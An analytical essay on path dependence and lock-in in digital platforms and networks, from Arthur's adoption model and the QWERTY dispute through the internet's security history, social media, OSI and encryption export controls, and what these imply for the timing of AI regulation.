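# Did the early design choices of digital platforms become locked in?

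## The question and how it can be tested

A small number of people made the early design choices behind digital platforms and networks. They decided in what order a feed would show its posts, what a new account would reveal to strangers, who could sell software for a phone, and how one computer would find another. Whether those choices became permanent is a question in the economics and history of technology. It also matters for AI policy, because people who want early rules for AI often cite the internet and social media as a warning. In June 2025, for example, a working group on the most advanced AI models, convened by California's governor, cited the founding of the internet as evidence that early design and governance choices can set a lasting course. If that is right, a legislature that waits until the harms of AI are clear may no longer be able to do much about them.

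*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes how both sides of a debate over regulation cite the internet's history. Opponents of regulation credit the hands-off internet policies of the 1990s with creating electronic commerce, while advocates of precaution blame two decades of lightly regulated social media for damage to mental health and democracy. Economists have argued over a narrower version of the lock-in question since the 1980s, mostly about the layout of the typewriter keyboard, and the analytical tools they developed can also be applied to feeds and app stores.

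### How an early lead can become permanent

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. The economist W. Brian Arthur published the standard model of it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (1989). The working-paper version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model in full.

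Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. One reason is the network effect. A telephone or messaging service, for example, is worth more to each user the more others use it. Another reason is that makers improve a product as they learn from its use.

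Suppose an R-type values A at 10 and B at 8, an S-type the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. For an R-type, then:

- value of A = 10 + 0.5 × (number who already have A)
- value of B = 8 + 0.5 × (number who already have B)

The R-type gives up their favourite when the second sum exceeds the first, which happens when B's lead is greater than (10 − 8) ÷ 0.5 = 4. The table shows an R-type arriving at different times.

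| Already have A | Already have B | Worth of A to an R-type | Worth of B to an R-type | R-type chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | A |
| 20 | 24 | 20 | 20 | either |
| 20 | 25 | 20 | 20.5 | B |
| 20 | 125 | 20 | 70.5 | B |

S-types already prefer B, so once B leads by more than four, every later buyer of either type chooses B and the lead can only grow. The same holds for A. Until one side gets that far ahead, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads and tails. If indifferent buyers stick with their natural taste, this random walk takes an average of 25 arrivals to put one technology five ahead, so even in a market of a million people, the first few dozen would on average settle the outcome.

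Arthur concluded that nobody can predict the winner from buyers' tastes and the technologies' qualities alone, because the order in which buyers arrive decides it. Small corrections also stop working as the lead grows. A subsidy of just over 0.5 would bring the next R-type back to A when B leads by 25 to 20, but it takes more than 50.5 when B leads by 125 to 20. Arthur compares this to an island where drivers may use either side of the road. Once most drive on the right, a modest reward for driving on the left will persuade nobody. None of this happens to technologies that grow more expensive as they spread, where a lead tends to correct itself. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

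Buyers in the model never switch, so it leaves out switching costs, which are whatever a user, firm or network operator loses or pays by moving to an alternative. In practice these costs are much of the reason people stay where they are. In the example above, one technology takes the whole market, but it is not a worse one, because A and B are mirror images and total value is the same whichever wins. A bad outcome requires some asymmetry between the technologies. In another of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and becomes the better technology once a few dozen people have it. Buyers who look only at today's value all choose A, so B never improves.

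### The keyboard dispute

In theory, then, a market can settle on an inferior product. The most famous claim that one has done so in practice concerns QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter by trial and error because its typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. E. Remington and Sons took over manufacture in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States had few more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. During the boom that followed, rivals brought out many other designs, including typewriters without typebars, some of which had a layout that David considered more sensible. Yet by the middle of the 1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

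David, an economic historian, gave three reasons why the QWERTY keyboard became locked in. The keyboard had to match the layout the typist had learned. Each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each additional machine made QWERTY a better layout to learn. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could cheaply change one, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had standardised the industry on "the wrong system" and that decentralised decisions had kept it on that system.

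Calling a standard "wrong" implies that there was a better one. For David, the better keyboard was the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. The strongest evidence that it was better came from wartime US Navy experiments. According to David, they had shown that retraining a typist on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

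The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis went looking for the Navy study. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) reported virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak, and their article *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) gave a more popular account of the search. The major libraries did not have the study, but a copy turned up with the organisation Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. In the experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. A comparison group of 18 typists who took further training on QWERTY started at 29 words a minute and gained 28%.

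That result is weaker than it looks, because the Navy measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak typists it compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raises the starting speed and lowers the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The report also left out how the Navy chose the QWERTY typists and whether their typewriters had been overhauled as recently as the others. The researcher Earle Strong later testified that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, ran the experiment.

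Strong ran his own test for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain on Dvorak the speed they had reached on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. Dvorak may still have a small edge. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both layouts and found Dvorak 4.0% faster. At that rate, a typist would need about 2,500 hours at the keyboard to recover Strong's hundred hours of retraining. That is more than a year of office work, compared with the ten days given in David's source.

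The original QWERTY layout was also a sensible design for early typewriters. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay identified the letters on neighbouring typebars in an 1896 Remington, which were prone to jam, and counted how often those letters occur side by side in *A Tale of Two Cities*. The count was 158 for QWERTY. On the same machine, it would have been 5,099 for Dvorak's layout and 9,649 for an alphabetical one.

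David did not accept Liebowitz and Margolis's version of the facts, and they are partisans too. Their article in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, openly defends markets. But their evidence is stronger than David's on the most important point, whether a much better keyboard was available. The QWERTY layout has outlived the jamming problem by a century, apparently with little harm to anyone. Laboratory evidence points the same way. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog essay by Jane Takes On History, cites 2009 experiments in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. However, participants in a laboratory have not spent years learning to use a product, as typists have.

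### Three degrees of path dependence

The dispute led Liebowitz and Margolis to separate claims that the word "path dependence" tends to blur. In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguished three degrees:

- **First-degree:** the starting point has lasting effects, but no harm follows. Someone parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life.
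- **Second-degree:** people choose sensibly on what they know, and later learn that another path would have been better.
- **Third-degree:** a better path is feasible and the relevant people know enough to see it, or could find out, yet the market does not take it.

Their illustration is the contest between the VHS and Betamax formats for home video. If the two were equally good, the victory of VHS was first-degree path dependence. If Betamax later turned out better in ways that early buyers could not have foreseen, it was second-degree. If most early buyers preferred Betamax but each chose VHS because they did not know the others agreed with them, it was third-degree. (In their reading of the record it was none of these, since VHS won by offering longer recording times.)

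Only third-degree path dependence is an error that someone could have remedied. The other kinds either did no harm or could not have been avoided with what anyone, including a regulator, knew at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis think the remediable kind is rare, because a person who can see the better path can usually profit from it. They rework Arthur's example of unequal technologies as a choice between two building sites, and calculate that the owner of the site with the better long-run prospects could spend up to 2,090 on attracting the first firms, against 1,450 for the owner of the other. The better site should therefore win even if its owner makes some mistakes.

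This argument is good where somebody owns the technology and can see ahead, but much weaker where nobody does. Liebowitz and Margolis also say that if getting everyone to move together costs more than it would gain, then no feasible alternative existed, and so there was no error. That comes close to ruling out error by definition, even though a law can sometimes arrange a joint move more cheaply than millions of separate users can.

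### The Collingridge dilemma

Second-degree path dependence matters most for AI policy because the usual worry about a new technology is that nobody yet knows what harm it will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known statement of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he writes that too little is known about harmful consequences early on to justify controlling a technology, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." Part of the later difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that groups with an interest in a technology's continuing grow up around it and obstruct control.

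People often cite the dilemma as a reason to regulate early, but early rules rest on guesses. Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive mandates for new technologies can write early assumptions into law, making the rule itself an early choice that is hard to undo. Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list some ways to do this, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. This advice does not depend on foreseeing the harm, so it is one of the few responses to second-degree path dependence that could work in advance.

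### Four questions to ask of each choice

The claim that early design choices became locked in is really several claims, and a history can support one of them and sink another. Four questions pull them apart:

1. When did someone make the choice, and how large was the product or network then?
2. Was a better alternative feasible, at the time or later?
3. Does the choice still govern most of the people it once governed?
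4. If it changed, who or what changed it?

The third question is about persistence, which means only that an early choice is still in force, for whatever reason. Lock-in is a stronger claim. It means that the choice persists despite a feasible better alternative, because changing it is too costly or requires too many parties to act at the same time. Some economists define lock-in more narrowly. An article on the legal site FindLaw uses the term only when the superior alternative is known and switching costs are not high. The wider sense is more useful for judging regulation because a law can reduce high switching costs, for instance by requiring a company to let customers take their data or contacts with them.

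A design choice counts as reversed if a replacement now applies to most of the people the original affected. It counts as partially reversed if the replacement applies only to some regions or age groups, or only as an option that users must find for themselves. The distinction matters because a company can truthfully announce that users may now turn a feature off while nearly all of them still have it on.

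Persistence alone does not establish lock-in. A design may last because it is still the best available, because the alternatives are no better, as with which side of the road people drive on, or because it makes money for its owner. A company is not locked in if it could change a setting for all its users overnight but keeps it because it is profitable. Its users may well be locked in if they would lose their contacts by leaving, so "better" in the second question has to mean better for a particular party. The remedies also differ. Rules that change what is profitable, or forbid the design, can work on a single owner at almost any date. The size of the installed base and the date of the attempt matter far more when thousands of independent parties have to change together.

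## The view that early choices bind

### California's report and the internet

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large AI models to test them and limit any risks they found. According to the extracts in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

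Newsom asked Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a report on the subject. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Fortune (2024) reported her view that it would harm American innovation. The report's case for early action is therefore hard to dismiss as the work of the bill's supporters.

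*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles for governing frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The final version, published in June 2025, does not back any particular bill. One principle is that early design choices "shape future technological and policy trajectories" and can "create enduring path dependencies". The main evidence for this principle is the history of the internet.

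The US Department of Defense built the early internet, and its first protocols (the rules computers follow to exchange data) served what Bommasani and colleagues call "a small, trusted community". Warnings about security came early. A 1976 article in *ACM Computing Surveys* documented 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and attributed them to the disorganised state of most operating systems. This is only indirect evidence about the network, since an operating system runs a single machine. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day.

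The government prosecuted Morris, who became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but nobody made structural repairs to the internet, which then became a commercial network. A 2002 study for the military's research agency listed internet providers, private network operators, governments, copyright holders and content companies among the parties with a stake in it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "the security flaws had effectively become locked in" and that the chance to secure the foundations had passed.

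This is a claim of lock-in in the full sense, because it implies that a better design was feasible and that the growing number of parties made it unattainable. The evidence on cost is imprecise. Bommasani and colleagues say the missed opportunity costs the United States millions of dollars a year, then put consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Neither figure isolates the losses that a different early design would have prevented, and whether anyone could have built a secure internet at the start is a separate question. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, disputes the historical account.

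Bommasani and colleagues draw the lesson that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". They argue that inaction now will have been very harmful if the people who fear the most extreme risks from AI turn out to be right, though they do not claim that a catastrophe is likely. They concede that frontier AI differs from the internet, since developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its deployment, but they still consider the principle of anticipating harm "equally applicable". The difference matters more than that phrase suggests. If the internet's flaws persisted because so many independent parties had to act together to fix them, then a technology whose owners keep more control should be easier to correct later.

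Another example from Bommasani and colleagues also weakens the case for urgency. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, when the car was already an old technology. As late as 1984, 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Bommasani and colleagues use the story to show that safety rules need not damage an industry, and they explain the difference in timing by saying that AI changes many times faster than cars did. They may well be right, but the case for early action then depends on the speed of AI, which cannot be established from the history of the internet.

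They recommend fairly modest measures: disclosure by developers, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. They also want governments to be able to revise the thresholds that determine which models a rule covers, so that the rules do not become rigid. Most of these measures would produce information without changing the design of AI systems.

### Software as a regulator

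Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who reviewed a draft of the California report, had explained a quarter of a century earlier why a technical design might matter as much as a statute. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig names four things that regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Online, the architecture is software. In a later magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), Lessig wrote that code "sets the terms on which life in cyberspace is experienced", including how easy it is to protect privacy or to censor speech.

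Software constrains people as they use it, whereas a law threatens a penalty that they can choose to risk. If a messaging service keeps no copies of messages, nobody can obtain copies from it, whatever the law says. If a social network shows every new profile to strangers, it exposes people who never made a decision about privacy. Programmers therefore settle questions that would otherwise fall to legislators. Lessig wanted the public to debate important kinds of software before they were adopted, much as it debates new laws.

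Lessig's position was more mixed than the common reading of this theory, that early designs are permanent. The draft lecture *Cyberspace's Constitution* (2000) describes the institutions, practices and shared understandings of online life as "relatively unplastic". In the book, however, Lessig warned about change. According to a review published by R Street, a think tank, Lessig thought that government and commerce could alter the internet's architecture, and feared that the changes that helped online business would erode freedom and privacy. Lessig adds to the lock-in view a reason to care about a design while it is in force, however long that is.

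### Social media and entanglement

The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of social media, made the best-known version of the argument about feeds. Its founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, and the historian Yuval Harari published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* in the New York Times in March 2023 (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They called social media humanity's first contact with AI, because software chose which posts people saw. They wrote that everyone now knows the downside, but nobody has dealt with it because too many institutions "have become entangled with it". They argued that society should act on the newer AI before politics, the economy and daily life depend on it.

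In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk from the same year, Harris and Raskin explained what they meant by entanglement. A teenager without a Snapchat or Instagram account is left out socially. Journalists need Twitter to promote their work. Election campaigns and information warfare are conducted on the same platforms. None of these groups chose to rank posts by predicted engagement, but each has organised itself around platforms that do. Harris and Raskin say this is "why it's now so hard to regulate".

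The view that early choices bind rests on a real mechanism, with two parts that call for different remedies. One is the network effect. A teenager, for example, stays on Instagram because friends are there. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, make a similar point about people who have spent years building a following and cannot take it elsewhere. They want regulators to let people move their personal data between AI services, and they call for action before "the consolidation of power renders it too late". The other part is political, since parties, newspapers and advertisers that rely on a platform have reasons to resist rules for it. Neither part is evidence that the feed's ranking method is itself hard to replace. The teenager would still find the same friends on Instagram if it showed their posts in chronological order.

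In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, applies the argument to privacy. Belli writes that strong privacy laws were rare and, where they existed, arrived long after companies had established their business models. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation ten years later. Belli reports that the trade in personal data for advertising still thrives, and expects worse from chatbots because people tell them directly what a social network had to infer.

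Late regulation may not be the whole explanation. Europe already had a general data protection directive in 1995, before Facebook existed, and the advertising model still developed under it. Weak enforcement would produce the same result as a late law. Belli's account also shows how easily the owner of a mature platform can change its rules. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed its public research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Belli concludes that researchers' access needs a legal guarantee. The episodes also suggest that size did not stop these companies from changing what they wanted to.

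### Regulatory debt

Governments also make early choices, including the choice to pass no law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that this choice becomes more harmful over time. They borrow the idea from "technical debt," a phrase the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992. A software team that takes shortcuts can ship a product sooner, but every later feature takes more work to build on the messy code, until the team has to stop and rebuild. Governments accumulate regulatory debt when they stretch laws written for other purposes to cover a new industry.

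Their recent example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an AI company, suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. They trace the older debt to the markets on which AI depends, including data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores. Congress never regulated the problems those markets raised, so a law that covers only a few AI companies will leave much of the problem in place.

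Ramzanali and Lenhart also discuss a proposal to model AI oversight on FINRA, the body through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. They reply that FINRA works only because it rests on nearly a century of federal securities law and answers to a government agency. This is a good reply to the proposal, but the example also weakens the view that late regulation is futile, because Congress passed those securities laws in the 1930s, long after stock exchanges had become established. Ramzanali and Lenhart themselves think the debt can be paid off, and they want Congress to do so by creating a new expert agency. They argue that delay makes regulation harder, which is a weaker claim than saying that the chance disappears, and easier to defend.

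### The argument step by step

Put together, these writers rely on three premises and a conclusion. Each makes a claim that the history of platforms and protocols could contradict.

1. **Early choices attract investment and habits.** Users learn a design, other businesses build on it, and its owner comes to depend on the revenue. It would count against this if the designs that people now find hard to change turned out to date from after the product was already large, or if users and businesses had shrugged when an early design disappeared.
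2. **Investment and habits raise the cost of change.** It would count against this if very large platforms or networks had replaced early designs quickly and cheaply, whether by choice or under a court order. So would finding that a design survives only because its owner profits from it, which is persistence without lock-in.
3. **Harms show late.** It would count against this if people had given specific and well-founded warnings while the product was still small. Regulators would then have lacked the will to act, and not the knowledge.
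4. **So the cheapest moment to act is before anyone has proved the harms.** It would count against this if early rules had often aimed at the wrong harm or become hard to repeal, or if late rules had worked about as well as early ones could have.

Supporters of early action disagree about whether harms appear late. Harris (2024), in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, argues that anyone who looked at the incentives could have predicted what social media would do, and recalls worrying about it as a design ethicist at Google more than a decade earlier. In a talk the next year, *The Narrow Path* (2025), Harris added that doubt continued even after there was evidence of harm. If so, the history of social media is closer to what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, where people could see the better path and did not take it. But a correct prediction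 proves little without a count of the warnings about other technologies that turned out to be wrong.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group that commented on the draft California report, gives a more persuasive reason why proof comes late. It argues that companies hold most of the information about their systems, so without action by policymakers, the evidence will develop too slowly to guide policy. On this view, a government can reduce the delay by requiring disclosure.

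Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs a further assumption, that an early rule would hit the right target. Suppose a rule costs 10 to impose now. If nobody imposes it and the harm appears, society suffers damage of 40 and then pays 100 to change an entrenched system, 140 in all. Acting early is worthwhile when:

- 10 < (chance that the harm appears) × (chance that the early rule prevents it) × 140

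If the chance of harm is 20% and an early rule has a 50% chance of preventing it, the right-hand side is 14, and the early rule is worth adopting. If the rule has only a 25% chance of preventing it, the right-hand side falls to 7, and waiting is better even though change will cost ten times as much later. A disclosure requirement that costs 2 would be worth adopting at 7, but only if it prevented harm as often as the stricter rule, and disclosure alone may not.

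## The views that early choices are revised, or last only while they pay

The lock-in view has two groups of critics, who also disagree with each other. Sceptics of regulation hold the correction view, that people correct designs as faults come to light and that the right moment for early action becomes clear only afterwards. Many critics of the large platforms hold the incentive view, that a design lasts because its owner, though able to change it, earns more by leaving it alone. On this view, the timing of a rule matters less than its effect on the owner's profits.

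### Correcting designs as problems appear

In March 2025 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, published a review by Milton Mueller, one of its founders, of the draft California report. Mueller mainly criticized "anticipatory governance", the idea that regulators can foresee the problems of a complex technology and prevent them while it is young. He considers this a fallacy familiar to historians, in which someone who knows the outcome picks out the decision that mattered and imagines an official who could have made it differently, although nobody then had the knowledge and often nobody had the power. Mueller therefore denies that there was any opportunity to secure the internet in the 1970s. In his view, the effects of a transformative technology appear only as people adopt it, so regulators can usefully anticipate them three or four years ahead at most.

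Mueller accepts path dependence and uses it in his argument. He writes that choices people make "in utter ignorance" strongly affect what better-informed people can choose later. Supporters of early rules largely agree, but they conclude that early choices deserve more care, while Mueller concludes that the ignorance is unavoidable, so people have to deal with problems as they arise. Liebowitz and Margolis would class path dependence that comes from unavoidable ignorance as second-degree.

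The review does not derive the limit of three or four years, but the earlier example of a rule that costs 10 shows how one could arise. If the harm has a 20% chance of appearing and would cost 140 in all, the rule is worth adopting only if it has more than a 36% chance of preventing it. Suppose the rule works for as long as its assumptions hold, and each year there is a 25% chance that events overturn them. The chance that the rule still works is then 42% after three years and 32% after four, so it is worth adopting against a harm three years away but not against one four years away.

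But the limit depends on the size of the harm. The same rule would be worth adopting against a harm eleven years away if that harm would cost 1,400. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe can therefore accept everything Mueller says about foresight and still want rules much earlier than he does.

Mueller supports some rules, but he wants them to apply to particular uses, such as flight control. He endorses the draft report's idea of judging AI by its marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. He also supports legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models for dangers, which more than 350 researchers and advocates requested in an open letter in March 2024. Such protection does not depend on a forecast, and Mueller nearly agrees with the people he criticises about it.

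Mueller's advice to respond as problems arise assumes that somebody will be able to. In March 2025 he saw no evidence that the most advanced models had been a "game-changer" in malware and similar attacks. Fifteen months later the US government concluded that Anthropic's newest models posed an urgent cybersecurity risk, and imposed the export control that Ramzanali and Lenhart describe. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the government was right to act but said it had no other regulatory tool. As Michael Aaron Cody recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The problem arose well within Mueller's three or four years, and the government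 had no suitable law ready.

The economist John Cochrane, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, reaches a similar position from the history of other technologies. His essay *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024), as summarised in Sooran's *Cochrane's Law*, argues that governments should not regulate AI until people have experienced its effects and costs. Cochrane asks whether a safety regulator looking at aeroplanes in 1910 could have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without killing air travel. In the conclusion, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he cites a passage by the economist Daron Acemoglu as an example of thinking he opposes. Acemoglu writes that disrupting complex social relations can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences, and that societies urgently need to pay more attention to how the next wave of innovation will affect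 their institutions. Both economists start from not knowing what the technology will do, which Acemoglu treats as a reason to examine it more closely now and Cochrane as a reason to leave it alone until its effects appear.

Aviation is well suited to waiting for failures and then fixing their causes. A crash is visible, investigators can usually find its cause, and the loss, however terrible, is limited to the people on board and on the ground. Engineers and regulators learned what to fix from thousands of crashes. The method works less well when a harm is spread thinly over millions of people and is hard to trace to a design, as critics allege of social media, and it cannot work when nobody survives to study the failure.

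### OSI and the internet

Mueller argues that governments cannot plan a network in advance, and his historical evidence is the fate of the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) protocols. The International Organization for Standardization began work on OSI in the late 1970s, as a full set of protocols that would let computers of any make exchange data. National delegations negotiated the specifications alongside the telephone authorities' standards body, part of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Governments then backed the result, and from 1990 the United States required federal agencies to specify OSI protocols when they bought new networking products.

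The internet's engineers circulated specifications freely and expected to see working programs before they treated a protocol as a standard. The OSI committees agreed on long documents first, and the products came late. US agencies kept buying equipment for the internet's protocols, TCP/IP, and in 1995 the government dropped its OSI requirement. Mueller credits the internet's victory to its community's commitment to "running code".

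He expects that early controls on the internet would have gone the same way, because everyone involved in setting them would have defended an existing interest. Telephone companies would have protected their revenue. Authoritarian governments would have used the International Telecommunication Union to keep out unwelcome information. Copyright owners would have sought controls that might have halted the transmission of digital files.

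The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Mueller draws, because the US government also backed the winning protocols. The Defense Department paid for the development of TCP/IP and made it the standard for military networks in 1982. A few years later the National Science Foundation required it on the academic network it funded. These were early decisions by public bodies, and they lasted. The two efforts differed in who decided and whether they had something that worked. A small group of researchers with a single funder could settle a question quickly, while the OSI delegations had to satisfy parties with opposed interests. This is a good reason to distrust negotiated designs, but it does little to show that early public action always fails.

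OSI also counts against another fear that Mueller's allies share, that an early rule will freeze the market around the wrong technology. The American purchasing requirement picked the wrong technology, but it did not freeze the market, and the government abandoned it after five years.

### Why locked-in rules seem worse

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, develops this fear of bad rules that nobody can remove at length in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He warns, much as Carvão and colleagues do, that premature regulation can itself lock in early designs. Regulators have to guess where a technology is going, and so end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". If a company chooses a poor design for itself, customers may leave for a rival, but a law that requires a poor design binds every company at once, so nobody remains free to show that another way works better.

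Rules also gain defenders among established companies. Nick Gillespie, writing in Reason in June 2026, recalls how Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, dropped his opposition to regulation in 2018. Zuckerberg said that a larger company has the resources to follow more rules, and that compliance might be harder for a smaller company starting out. Dickinson gives the example of a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Among small competitors to the major networks, Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Established companies that have already paid for compliance have little reason to want such a law repealed.

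Government procedure makes correction harder still. American agencies face so many required analyses and legal challenges when they issue a rule that they often avoid updating old ones, a problem legal scholars call ossification. Dickinson adds that agencies then turn to informal guidance and enforcement, for which they are less accountable. In a post in October 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because later rules may become excessive. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) notes that the post offered no data.

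This is the lock-in argument applied to laws instead of designs. People invest in complying with a rule, which makes it harder to remove, and its faults become clear only later. Anyone who accepts this argument about laws but rejects it about software needs to explain the difference. They could answer that markets correct mistakes faster than legislatures, but the evidence for that is mixed. For example, the European Commission has already extended some deadlines under the European Union's AI Act.

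Dickinson would rely on general laws already in force, such as negligence liability, contract law and the criminal law of fraud, which courts would apply to AI as disputes arise. This avoids guessing, but courts usually act after somebody has suffered harm and can prove who caused it. Courts also follow precedent, so the first rulings on a new technology can themselves become early choices.

### The encryption controls

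American controls on encryption offer a longer test of whether a bad rule can last. Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, cited them in a September 2026 essay on government control of AI, in the newsletter *Hardcore Software*, as an example of a pattern in which the US government controlled a technology and also abused it. Two months earlier, in a conversation with Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini, *Steven Sinofsky: AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (2026), he argued that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they understood it and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that published the conversation, invests in AI companies, and Sinofsky is a board partner there.

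Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, describes cryptography before the 1970s as a secret pursuit of government spies, who had a monopoly in practice if not in law. When universities and companies took it up, American export law still classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad. In the 1990s the export versions of web browsers used keys of only 40 bits. A machine that tries a billion keys a second can test all 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes, but would need about 10 billion trillion years to test all the possible 128-bit keys used in the American versions.

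Pessimists Archive's *Joe Biden Kicked Off the Encryption Wars* reports that export controls on encryption stunted the growth of American software companies in foreign markets, and that Bill Gates of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt, later the head of Google, lobbied to relax them. A graduate student, a junior lawyer and a young digital rights group, whom Richman (2026) calls unlikely heroes in *Privacy's Defenders Podcast*, also challenged the controls. The student, Daniel Bernstein, sued the government in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program, and a federal judge ruled the next year that computer code is speech under the First Amendment. By about 2000 the Clinton administration had relaxed the export controls and stopped pressing for controls on encryption inside the United States.

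In 2015, fifteen years after the government gave up its export policy, researchers found that many websites could still fall back on the weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could force some browsers to accept them and then break the connection's encryption. Software makers had built the weak option into their products to satisfy a law, and operators all over the world had left it switched on. This is the episode's best support for Dickinson's worry that law can lock in a design.

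The history of the rule itself gives less support to the correction view. A lawsuit and lobbying by an industry that had grown large ended the controls, but only late. The government had imposed them because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications, which weak encryption abroad made easier, and not because officials misunderstood a new invention. The rule lasted as long as it was worth more to the government than the trouble it caused. The government made the same calculation within weeks over the export control of June 2026. It lifted that control once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards, and Cody argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere.

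Both controls were executive actions, which an administration can drop without approval from Congress. Their repeal is weak evidence of how easily a legislature would remove a mistaken statute.

### Designs that last because they pay

Meredith Whittaker, president of the non-profit foundation behind the messaging app Signal, draws a different lesson from the fight over encryption. In a 2024 keynote published by Signal, she said that the strategic mistake of the 1990s was to trust industry and "the free market" while treating government as the only threat to fundamental rights. Campaigners won the argument about what the state could forbid, and choices about privacy and expression passed to "a handful of private companies". Her account partly supports the lock-in view, because she traces today's problems to an early mistake. But that mistake was about who controls the design, and whoever controls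 it can change it at any time.

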